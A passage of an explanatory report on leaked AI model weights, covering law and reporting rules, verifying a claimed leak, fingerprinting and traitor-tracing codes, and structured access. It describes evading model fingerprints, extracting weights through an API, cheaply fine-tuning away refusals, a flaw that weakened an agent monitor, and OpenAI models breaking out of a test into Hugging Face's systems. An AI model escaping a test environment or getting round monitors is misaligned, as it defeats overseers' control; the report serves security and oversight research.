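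The well-known rulings are about whether a model contains other people's works, and none of them gives a developer any rights over a leaked file. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had stored song lyrics in their weights, which infringed the songwriters' rights. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of the pictures used in training. Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta* describes how authors suing Meta argued that LLaMA itself was a "derivative work" of their books, a claim the judge dismissed in 2023. Plagiarism Today reports that commentators noticed Meta's awkward position, since the company had trained on other people's copyrighted works without permission and then used copyright to protect the result.

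### Criminal charges

To convict someone of stealing trade secrets, a US federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner and knew that the owner would be harmed. A recipient who sells weights to a competitor easily meets this test. One who releases them publicly out of enthusiasm might too, since anyone may profit from them, but a jury could find the intent much harder to see.

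The main federal law against hacking is of little use against such leaks. In Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court held in 2021 that a person entitled to obtain information does not break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. An approved researcher who downloads a model and then publishes it seems to be in much the same position.

A less familiar federal law, passed in 2005, comes closer to covering these leaks. The law makes it a crime to put certain works on a public network before their commercial release, if the person knew or should have known that such a release was planned. Congress had films and music in mind, but the law also covers computer programs. It might apply to a model like SDXL 0.9, which leaked a few weeks before the finished version came out. But prosecutors would have to prove that weights are a computer program and that copyright protects them, and neither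 is settled.

The best-known criminal case about AI secrets differs from a typical leak of model weights. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied thousands of pages of confidential files to a personal account while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

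Ding was an employee who took technical documents for private gain and tried to keep them from becoming public. Google could trace the files to his account, and they were still secret when he was charged. Prosecutors would have none of these advantages against a recipient who leaked weights anonymously. The conviction may deter someone planning to sell a model, but it is little guide to how the law would affect someone who wants to release one to everyone.

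### What the senators asked Meta

With the leaker unknown, politicians questioned the developer, Meta. On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee on technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg with nine questions and asked for answers within nine days. Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) put the word "leak" in inverted commas and argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" because its protections seemed minimal.

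Several of the questions were about how Meta had restricted access to the model. They covered how many researchers Meta had approved, what criteria it had used, and what it had done to stop them from publishing the weights. There was also a request for copies of any takedown notices. Other questions were about whether Meta had considered giving access through an API or on its own machines, and when it thought researchers needed the full model.

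The criticism of Meta's foresight was fair, since a leak is hard to avoid with so many recipients. But the senators were inconsistent about how Meta had released LLaMA. They described how Meta had limited it to approved researchers, then called it an open-source model and objected to its "unrestrained and permissive" distribution. Their best example was that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a note posing as someone's son in need of money. This concerned LLaMA's lack of refusal training, which Meta could have fixed without preventing a leak.

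A letter from two senators does not oblige anyone to answer. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that Zuckerberg declined to comment and that experts worried about the letter's effect on open-source AI. Meta continued with its plans for a commercial release, according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*, and published Llama 2 six weeks after the letter.

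### Reporting duties in California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if this "results in death or bodily injury", so a leak on its own is not reportable. The developer would have to wait until somebody was hurt and then connect the injury to the leaked copy, which it cannot monitor. Another part of the definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars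 of damage.

A separate duty, more relevant to leaks, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This includes uploads by recipients, who are external parties. The law sets no minimum standard, but a developer that promises to mark every copy and then doesn't can be fined.

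Developers must also publish a report on a new model before they deploy it. Giving the model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can send weights to testers without publishing a report. Giving an early copy to a paying customer would probably count.

New York originally went further. The version of its bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of the weights as a safety incident if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been injured. The developer then had 72 hours to report it. A leak of a dangerous model would very likely have qualified.

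That version never took effect. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating a replacement, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement (New York State Senate, 2026) keeps the 72-hour deadline but adopts California's definition, including its requirement of death or bodily injury. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

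Illinois has followed the same pattern with a law its governor signed in July 2026. Most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the duty to publish a framework, including protections for weights, begins a year later.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reporting a leak is a form of transparency, and a report would be useful long before anyone is hurt. Other developers could check whether they had trusted the same recipient, and software companies could prepare for attacks by people using the leaked model.

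### The European code

The European Union's rules are stricter on paper. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must protect those models with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" throughout a model's life. They must also describe their security measures to the office and compare them with guidance such as RAND's study of weight protection.

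The deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach" is five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The breach doesn't have to injure anyone, so the loss of a powerful model's weights could be reportable at once. A leak by a recipient fits the term slightly awkwardly, because someone who uploads a file they lawfully received has not broken into anything. But the AI Office would probably care more about where the weights ended up than about how they left.

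The code also requires signatories to run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or alter unreleased weights, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. These checks would not have covered the person who leaked Miqu, because that person worked for a customer.

Signing the code is voluntary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and developers may show in other ways that they meet the Act's requirements. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. The requirements have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

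### Would a leak like LLaMA's count today?

LLaMA was far too small for any of these rules. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so the largest version needed about:

6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.5 × 10^23 operations

LLaMA was trained with about 180 times less compute than the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25, which is 18 times more than LLaMA used, although the Commission can designate smaller models. The table also shows what would happen if a model above the thresholds leaked in the same way and nobody had yet been hurt.

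| Rule | Status in December 2026 | LLaMA itself | A larger model, no injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Not covered | No report required |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Replaced before taking effect | Not covered | Report within 72 hours, if the leak showed an increased risk of critical harm |
| New York, final RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Not covered | No report required |
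| EU, AI Act and code of practice | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Not covered unless designated | Probably a report within 5 days |

The thresholds are based on computing power, not ability, so they exclude strong models that took less to train. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best open models of 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the European threshold but well below the American one of 10^26. As training methods improve, developers can build more capable models without reaching the American threshold. China's draft export controls partly avoid this problem by also covering the ten most capable models, whatever their size.

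Computing power has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before training begins, while a model's abilities are uncertain until afterwards. California's legislators found that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, and told the state's technology department to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The duty of care could matter more for leaks than the state reporting rules because, depending on how Congress words it, a court might have to decide whether a developer was careless to give so many people the weights.

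## Checking that a leak is genuine and tracing who leaked it

People could check a copy of the Llama 3.1 weights against Meta's official files within a day, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed where Miqu came from. Without official files or confirmation from the developer, people who find a supposed leak have to work out whether the file holds a trained model, and then which developer trained it. The developer also wants to know whose copy was leaked. These questions need different evidence, and answering one convincingly does little to answer the others.

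### Is it a trained model?

In November 2026, on a Hugging Face page called *numbat*, an anonymous user called burner22 offered what was supposedly Anthropic's next large model, saved before its main training had finished. The upload was to consist of 772 files totalling 7.72 TB. burner22 claimed the model had about 14 trillion weights, but Hugging Face displayed 6.8 trillion.

That mismatch looks damning, but it may only reflect how the file stores its weights. burner22 gave the format as NVFP4, a 4-bit format for Nvidia's chips. *Behemoth-128B-v3*, the page of an unrelated model in the same format, describes groups of 16 weights that share an 8-bit scaling factor. Sixteen 4-bit weights take 8 bytes and the scaling factor takes one more, so each group needs 9 bytes:

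7.72 trillion bytes ÷ 9 × 16 = 13.7 trillion weights

This agrees with burner22's rounded figure. Software usually packs two 4-bit weights into one byte, so a program that counts each byte as one weight will find only half of them, or about 6.9 trillion. The match isn't exact, because including the scaling factors would give 7.7 trillion. Hugging Face may have left out the scaling factors, or some files may have been missing when it counted, since burner22 was asking visitors to be patient while everything uploaded.

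So the mismatch is poor evidence of a hoax. But the agreement between 7.72 TB and 14 trillion weights is also poor evidence of a real model, because anyone can create files of the right size. The page for *leviathan-19t* describes a model of 19 trillion weights, all of them zero. According to the model's creator, Hugging Face calculates the number of weights from each file's header, which lists the names and dimensions of the blocks of numbers inside, and never reads the numbers. Such a model also requires little data to be uploaded, because Hugging Face transfers identical chunks only once. An earlier model of zeros, *vacuum-16t*, took up 8.25 TB of its owner's storage allowance after an upload of about 692 kilobytes.

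People would soon realize that a file of zeros wasn't Anthropic's work, but a hoaxer could write a short program that fills the files with random numbers in a plausible range. These files would pass most of the checks that burner22 offered as proof. burner22 pointed out that the sizes, the index and the number of blocks agreed, that the scaling factors fitted the weights, and that the accompanying program had a place for every block. A generator that follows the format correctly will produce all of this automatically. The training log and test results are text files, which are even easier to invent.

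burner22's other argument was the name. burner22 quoted a comment from the Claude Code source code that Anthropic had accidentally published in March 2026: "Remove this section when we launch numbat." A viral post had called the accident an April Fools' prank full of made-up codenames, but Lead Stories' *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who confirmed it. If the comment is genuine too, it shows that Anthropic had something called numbat. It can't connect these files to it, because by November every hoaxer had been able to read the same code for months.

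The best test is to run the model on ordinary text. burner22's version chooses between 131,072 possible tokens at each step. An untrained model does about as well as guessing at random among all of them, while a good trained model narrows the choice to the equivalent of a few dozen or fewer, which a file of random numbers can't do. burner22 warned that the output would be raw because the model had not yet learned to chat. But the files supposedly came from training step 1,830,000 of about 1,960,000 (93%), and a model at that stage should still continue a newspaper article fluently.

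Few people could run a 7.72 TB model, which needs about 97 graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each just to hold it and takes a week to download at 100 megabits per second. An easier check needs only the file with the embedding table, which gives each token its own list of numbers. That file is about 10 GB and takes less than 15 minutes to download at that speed. In a trained model, the lists for "Paris" and "London" are much more alike than two lists picked at random. A careful hoaxer could copy the table from a published model, but somebody could then find the original.

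Opening a file like this to check it can also be risky, because a fake leak of a famous model would be a good way to spread malicious software. The format that burner22 used for the weights holds only numbers, but the page also included a program for loading them and suggested a setting that lets such a program run on the user's computer.

Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed or denied that the files are its own, and nobody appears to have shown the complete model producing sensible text. Until someone does, a hoax is the more likely explanation, because burner22 provided a lot of evidence, but all of it is easy to forge. Even if the files are genuine, on present evidence this would not count as a leak by a recipient, because burner22 described them as a copy for Anthropic's own evaluation team, which would point to an employee or a thief.

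### Whose model is it?

The developer can usually tell within minutes whether a leak is genuine by comparing the file with its own weights. Separately trained models have almost unrelated weights, even if their architecture is identical. Quantising a model changes each weight only slightly, and ordinary retraining doesn't change most of them much, so a copy modified in these ways still resembles the original very closely.

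Outsiders can do the same only if they have the original, and a developer won't publish secret weights so that others can check a leak. Outsiders may also have no leaked file to compare, because a company could run the model behind its own website, where customers see only the answers. Asking the model who made it doesn't help, since many models have trained on text written by other companies' chatbots, and some will give the wrong name.

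Researchers have therefore looked for questions that produce a particular answer from only one model. Martin Gubri and colleagues published TRAP, an early method for language models, in 2024. They asked a model for a random number and added a string of odd-looking text, which they had adjusted by computer until their own model nearly always gave one chosen number, such as 314. Other models given the same string produced other numbers. With a single question, TRAP identified the right model more than 95% of the time and wrongly flagged another model less than 0.2% of the time.

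An error rate of 0.2% is low when testing one suspect, but a developer that tests 500 innocent services has up to a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Asking for a second number solves this if the errors are independent, because both answers would match by accident only about 4 times in a million. A bigger weakness is that the added text looks like gibberish, so whoever runs the suspect model can learn to recognise the test.

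Newer methods plant the unusual answers during training. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, start with natural-looking prompts and choose answers that are sensible but uncommon. They list the words that the model might say next in order of probability, skip the likeliest ones that together account for 80%, and pick one of the next three at random. Then they retrain the model to give that answer. Because the change is small, they could plant 24,576 such pairs in a Llama model with 8 billion weights without noticeably harming it. (They call each pair a fingerprint. If every copy contains the same pairs, they are a watermark in the sense used here.)

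They also give an upper limit on false claims. Another model has at most a one-in-three chance of hitting on each planted answer, because the developer picked it secretly from three. Suppose that the developer tries 100 prompts and claims the model as its own if more than 60 answers match. The chance of wrongly claiming somebody else's model is then at most:

e^(−2/100 × (60 − 100/3)²) = 0.0000007

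That is less than one in a million, even though the developer allows 39 of the answers to be lost. The developer needs this allowance because retraining a model erases some of its planted answers. When Nasery, Hayase and colleagues retrained their marked model on Stanford's Alpaca examples, it kept more of its planted answers than models marked with earlier methods.

A single model needs thousands of pairs because proving ownership can use them up. Once the developer has shown a prompt to a court or a hosting company, anyone running a stolen copy may learn of it and block it. At 100 prompts per dispute, 24,576 pairs would last 245 disputes.

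*EverTracer* (2025) trains the model on a secret set of texts rather than on special answers, and later checks whether a suspect model predicts those texts unusually well. This check requires the probabilities the suspect model assigns to each word, which many online services don't reveal.

All these methods work much less well against someone determined to avoid detection. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten of them and evaded between 65% and 100% of the checks while keeping the model useful. But in their tests the adversary ran the model and controlled what anyone querying it saw. When a leaker uploads the weights to a public site, the developer can download them and query the model on its own machines.

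Comparing answers has exposed at least one unacknowledged copy. In 2024 the makers of Llama3-V withdrew it after other people's tests showed that it derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which they had not credited. Those tests were possible because MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 was public. Outsiders can't test numbat this way because they have no genuine version to question. Even if the files did produce text in the style of Claude, they could come from another model trained to imitate Claude.

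### Whose copy was it?

A watermark can't identify the leaker, because every recipient's copy contains the same one. The simplest alternative is to keep a record of exactly which file went to whom, after making a trivial change to each. It fails as soon as somebody quantises the model, which hobbyists did to LLaMA within about a week. A useful fingerprint has to be in the weights themselves and survive rough treatment. One common way to make one works as follows:

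1. The developer draws a random code of zeros and ones for each recipient and keeps a private register of the codes.
2. For each position in the code, the developer picks a secret recipe, which multiplies thousands of weights by fixed positive or negative numbers and adds up the results. A total above zero counts as a 1 and a total below zero as a 0.
3. The developer retrains the recipient's copy a little, until every total has the right sign and the model still does its job.
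4. After a leak, the developer applies the same recipes to the leaked file and reads off the code.
5. The developer compares it with every code in the register.

A recipe with only four weights, 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, might add the first two and subtract the others. The total is −0.2, so the position reads 0. The developer could change it to a 1 by raising the first two weights by 0.06 and lowering the other two by the same amount, which makes the total 0.04. With thousands of weights in the recipe, each needs to move far less. Having many weights also limits the damage from rounding, which raises some weights and lowers others, so much of the error cancels out.

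The leaked code can identify the leaker even if it contains some errors. With 128 positions, an innocent recipient's code matches it at 64 positions on average. If a quarter of the positions in the leaked code have flipped, the leaker's code still matches at 96. An innocent recipient's code would match at 96 or more positions by chance about 6 times in a billion.

Huili Chen and colleagues published DeepMarks, an early system of this kind, in 2019. Its codes were meant to identify both single leakers and groups of recipients who had combined their copies.

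*Who Leaked the Model?* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) cites the LLaMA leak as a reason for the work. It deals with federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals or banks train a model together without sharing their data, so a central server has to send each of them a copy. The researchers marked each copy by training it to react to special images, rather than by hiding a code in the weights. Each recipient had a separate set of images with a hidden key. Before sending a copy, the server temporarily replaced the model's last layer with one that had an output for every recipient, trained the model to choose the right output for that recipient's images, and then put the original layer back. To trace a leak, the server swapped the special layer in again, tested every recipient's images, and identified the recipient whose images most often produced the right output.

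Without the special layer, recipients had to share the model's ordinary outputs, and Yu and colleagues identified the right one of 100 only 6% of the time. With it, they were right every time in tests with 40 to 600 recipients. The margin shrank as the number of recipients grew. The leaker's images worked 99% of the time with 40 recipients but only 73% with 600, although no innocent recipient's images came close. Retraining the leaked model or removing up to half its weights caused no wrong identifications. But the models were small image classifiers, and the main experiments did not cover quantisation or recipients who combine their copies.

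In *ZK-Trace*, Karim, Raichur and colleagues (2026) describe a way to trace who leaked a model. They designed it for a network of stations that detect jamming of satellite navigation, any of which might leak the classifier it receives. They put a 512-position code into 4,800 of the model's numbers. In tests with 10 and 40 recipients, on jamming signals and on small photographs, they identified the right recipient in all 1,000 trials and never accused an innocent one. In a stricter evaluation, they accused someone only if the calculated chance of naming an innocent recipient was below one in a thousand, and they still traced all 160 single copies.

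Each marked copy lost about 4.5 percentage points of accuracy. A customer who pays for a model would notice that, and a researcher who measures the model's abilities would get slightly wrong results. Karim and colleagues report excellent results after retraining and after quantisation to 2 bits, but these seem to concern a separate mark that shows who helped to train the shared model, so it is uncertain whether the recipients' codes survive such changes. Quantisation to 2 bits also made the model nearly useless, cutting its accuracy on jamming signals from 93% to 29%, so a test at 4 bits would be more realistic.

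For language models, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues suggest giving each recipient a different selection of planted answers. Their 24,576 pairs are plenty for this. No one seems to have published a test of the whole tracing process on a large language model, with many recipients, ordinary retraining, 4-bit quantisation and a count of false accusations. Developers may have run such tests privately. Outsiders also can't tell how much editing the identifier in Google's AlphaFold 3 files would survive.

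### When recipients combine their copies

Two recipients who trust each other can average their copies, weight by weight. Since the copies are nearly identical, the average usually works as well as either of them. Its fingerprint is a mixture:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second recipient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
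| Averaged copy | 1 | ? | ? | 1 | 0 | ? | 1 | 0 |

Averaging two copies reliably preserves only the positions where their codes agree, because both copies push the total in the same direction there. Where the codes differ, the two pushes roughly cancel, and small chance variations determine how the position reads.

*Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* points out that one dishonest participant can pose as several. The same trick would work on an application form like Meta's or Google's if nobody checked the applicants carefully.

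With two colluders, simple random codes still work. Half the positions agree and survive, and each colluder matches about half of the rest, so each matches the leaked file at about 75% of positions, compared with 50% for an innocent recipient. Three colluders who could see and edit individual positions would be much harder to catch. All three codes agree at a quarter of the positions. At the others, two colluders have one value and the third has the other, and they could always choose the value that only one of them has. Each colluder would then match the leaked file at:

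1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2

An innocent recipient gets exactly that score. Plain averaging doesn't produce it, because an average tends to follow the majority, and secret recipes make the positions hard to see. But the designer of a code wants a guarantee that holds whatever the colluders do.

The codes in DeepMarks give every group of colluders, up to a certain size, its own pattern of surviving positions. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) notes that such schemes treat collusion as averaging the weights. They also depend on reading the code correctly, since one wrong position can turn one group's pattern into another's. When Karim and colleagues tried codes of this type on their own models, where some misreadings were unavoidable, the codes pointed to an innocent recipient in half of all cases.

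The mathematician Gábor Tardos found a more robust solution in 2003. His method draws a secret probability for each position, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 there with that probability. At many positions nearly everyone has the same value, so colluders probably agree there and can't remove it. If the rare value appears in the leaked file, it points to the few recipients who were given it.

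The scoring reflects this. Suppose a 1 had a 5% probability and the leaked file has a 1. A recipient who also has a 1 gains √(0.95/0.05) = 4.36 points, and a recipient with a 0 loses √(0.05/0.95) = 0.23 points. An innocent recipient has a 1 only 5% of the time, so their average score is zero. The colluders' combined score rises with the length of the code, and the developer accuses anyone whose score passes a threshold.

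For up to c colluders and a probability ε of accusing any particular innocent recipient, Tardos's code needs 100 × c² × ln(1/ε) positions, with the logarithm rounded up. For three colluders and ε = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.9, which rounds up to 7:

100 × 3² × 7 = 6,300 positions

A developer with many recipients needs a smaller ε. If each of 1,000 innocent recipients has a 0.1% risk of being accused, the chance of accusing at least one could be as high as 63%. Reducing that chance to 0.1% means setting ε at one in a million, which doubles the length to 12,600 positions.

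Later mathematicians kept the c², which Tardos had proved unavoidable, but greatly reduced the factor of 100. Boris Škorić and colleagues counted positions with a 0 in the leaked file as well as those with a 1, and others improved the analysis. For planning, Karim and colleagues estimate the factor as π²/2, or about 4.9. The table compares the two for ε = 0.001 and a code that the developer can read without errors.

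| Colluders | Tardos's original length | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,800 | 137 |
| 3 | 6,300 | 307 |
| 5 | 17,500 | 853 |
| 10 | 70,000 | 3,409 |

The later figures are somewhat too low for small groups, because the estimate is exact only for large ones. If misreading flips 15% of positions, the code also has to be about twice as long. For ten recipients, three colluders and that rate of misreading, the estimate is 835 positions. Karim and colleagues used 2,048 to be safe.

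The shorter code, with 512 positions, was meant for two colluders. It traced 712 of 720 averaged pairs without implicating an innocent recipient. It caught 95% of groups of three on jamming signals and 75% on photographs, but at most 15% of groups of eight. When it failed on these larger groups, it usually identified nobody, which is better than implicating an innocent recipient.

All of this assumes that colluders can't change the positions where they agree. That is reasonable for a film, where too much editing ruins the picture, but less so for a model, because anyone who has the weights can keep training them. Karim and colleagues found that training a fresh model to imitate the marked one removed the code from the weights. This takes more work than uploading a file, so a leaker like llamanon may not bother, but a company that intended to use a stolen model might.

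Other researchers have tried to protect marks that show up in a model's answers. *BlackCATT* (2026) confirms that just planting a different mark in each copy isn't enough, and describes a method that simulates averaged copies during training so that the marks survive. The marks also mostly survived when colluders combined some layers from one copy with some from another. The paper warns that a participant might leak an earlier, less protected version, so a developer who sends out several versions has to mark all of them properly.

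*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that when people combine their copies of an image generator, the result can carry a mark that doesn't reliably match any of them. It proposes building the copies so that combining them spoils the model. If that works, the combined model isn't worth leaking, and the developer doesn't need to identify the colluders.

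### What a match proves

A good match is strong evidence that the leaked file came from a particular copy, though its strength depends on the number of recipients and on whether the developer fixed the threshold for a match in advance. A developer that names the closest match without a threshold will always accuse someone, even if the file came from somewhere else.

Matching a leaked file to a particular copy does not identify the person who leaked it. Where many people share one copy, as they apparently do with AlphaFold 3 at York, the leaker could be a student, an administrator, or an intruder who stole a password. In Miqu's case, a mark in the file could at best have pointed to Mistral's customer. Identifying the customer's employee who leaked it would have required other evidence, such as access records or a confession.

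A fingerprint can't rule out the developer either. The developer made the marked copy and may still have a duplicate. If an employee leaks that duplicate, its code will point to the recipient. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't tell these two cases apart. They do have the developer commit to the register of codes beforehand, so the developer can't rewrite it later to frame someone.

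Deleting each marked copy after delivery would reduce the problem, though the recipient would have to trust the developer to do it. Cryptographers have also designed protocols for digital goods in which the seller never sees the buyer's finished copy, so only the buyer could have leaked it. These would be much harder to use for a model of several hundred gigabytes, whose mark has to be trained into the weights, than for a song. Without a protocol like this, a recipient accused based on a fingerprint can reasonably ask who else had the same file.

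## Ways to give access without handing over a copy

A recipient who never has the file can't leak it, and can't be blamed for a leak traced to a marked copy. The developer can let outsiders work with the model on the developer's own machines, or inside hardware that hides the weights from the person using it. *Structured access*, by Toby Shevlane, starts from the fact that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use, so a developer can let people use the model without giving them the file.

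Publishing only part of a model doesn't achieve the same thing. In 2019 researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online could use the model without restriction, and everyone else couldn't use it at all.

The table lists the main arrangements, roughly in order of how much they give the recipient. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates while producing an answer.

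| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | Research it rules out | Trust that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling interface | Prompts | Text | Retraining, study of internals, exact repeats after the developer changes the model | Users must guard their logins, and the developer must run the model it names |
| API with fine-tuning (retraining on the user's examples) | Prompts and training examples | Text from a retrained version | New training methods, and examples the developer rejects | As above, and the developer sees the user's data |
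| Remote study of internals | Analysis programs | Results, such as activations | Quick, unplanned exploration | Reviewers must spot programs that smuggle out weights |
| Supervised work on the premises | Evaluators and some of their tools | A report, after the developer's review | Independent repetition of the work | Evaluators must keep secrets, and readers must rely on a report they can't check |
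| Encrypted weights in protected hardware | The encrypted file and the user's prompts | Whatever the approved program releases | Whatever that program doesn't allow | The chipmaker, the program's authors and whoever houses the machine |

### Prompts, answers and retraining

Some of OpenAI's GPT-2 partners may have had only a sampling interface, which is enough to study whether readers believe machine-written news. The developer can also set rules for how people use the model. For GPT-3, OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. OpenAI says that since GPT-4, outside groups have tested early versions of its models before release.

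A tester who sees only a model's text output needs many tries to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, the tester needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the interface also returned the probability of each token, the tester could calculate the chance of that exact answer in one pass.

But developers hesitate to return more than text because the extra detail can give away part of the weights. OpenAI's small model ada ended each step by multiplying 1,024 internal numbers by a large table to produce scores for about 50,000 tokens, so every score was a combination of the same 1,024 numbers. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this to recover a table equivalent to the original for ada and a second small model, for less than $20. Their method worked only on the last layer, and OpenAI changed its API afterwards.

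An API with fine-tuning lets the recipient adapt the model without receiving it. The developer can leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra numbers for each customer. A block of 8,192 × 8,192 weights holds 67 million numbers, while a common kind of add-on for it needs only:

2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers

That is 0.4% of the block, so a developer can store thousands of customers' versions cheaply.

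Retraining can also remove a model's refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the API on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with nearly any harmful request. When people retrain a model through an API, the developer can screen their examples and delete any version that proves unsafe, which it can't do with a leaked file. Screening also hinders testers who want to know how easily someone with the weights could remove the refusals, so the developer has to exempt that work.

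### Studying the internals from a distance

*Structured access* suggests that a researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model, and the developer would run it and send back the results. Alternatively, approved researchers could get deeper access through the interface if they promised not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. The chapter leaves open how deep this access could safely go, and whether researchers could look at single neurons or only at whole layers.

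Researchers can work with a model's internals without having a copy of the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service based at Northeastern University in Boston, lets researchers write short programs that read or change a model's activations, and runs those programs on its own machines. But it hosts openly published models, so it doesn't need to prevent programs from copying the weights.

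A developer with secret weights does have to worry, and the amount of legitimate data makes the checking harder. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each of which passes on 16,384 numbers for every token. At 2 bytes each, one token produces:

126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 4.1 MB

Processing about 196,000 tokens of text, the length of a long novel, would produce as much data as the model's 810 GB of weights. Researchers can avoid transferring most of this data by calculating averages or running their tests on the developer's machines and taking away only the results. This suits researchers with a definite hypothesis, but it is slow and frustrating for those still exploring, because every new idea needs another program and perhaps another review.

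Small developers may not be able to afford such a service. *Structured access* proposes a shared platform that would host many developers' models, with experts deciding who may do what. This would also take some decisions away from the developers, who have a commercial interest in them. But a platform that held many companies' secret weights would be a very attractive target for thieves.

### Working on the developer's premises

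Remote access to a model's internals requires login details that work over the internet, which somebody can steal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators can safely see more if they come to the developer's offices. The developer can have them use its own computers, escort them, have them work in a locked room and check what they take away. Lawyers in American patent cases already read the other side's source code this way, on a secured computer that nobody may copy from.

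In March 2026 one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, and so much less likely to monitor them. METR considered the flaw very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. That July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Even on site, they could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data.

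The conditions for access can be strict. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for six weeks of work starting in December 2026. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves each visitor, supplies the devices and decides on requests for more access. It may ask for confidential information to be removed from the report, and Transluce cannot publish anything about internal-only models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

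These terms don't give Transluce a copy of the weights. A visitor could still remember a trade secret, and might later work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period, like the one some American bank examiners have, before evaluators can take such a job. They note that an evaluator under this rule might be less of a risk than an employee who is free to change companies.

On-site work can't provide access for a whole research field. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that spent four months inside OpenAI. By comparison, more than 100,000 people asked Meta for LLaMA.

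### Encrypted weights on the recipient's machines

A hospital that won't send patient records to a developer could run an encrypted model on its own machines. Some processors have a protected mode, which engineers call a trusted execution environment, that keeps a program's memory encrypted even from the computer's owner. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file.
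2. The recipient's machine starts in protected mode and loads a program that the developer has approved.
3. The hardware produces a signed statement of exactly which program it loaded.
4. The developer checks the signature and releases the key to that machine.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected memory, takes the recipient's prompts and returns only the answers.

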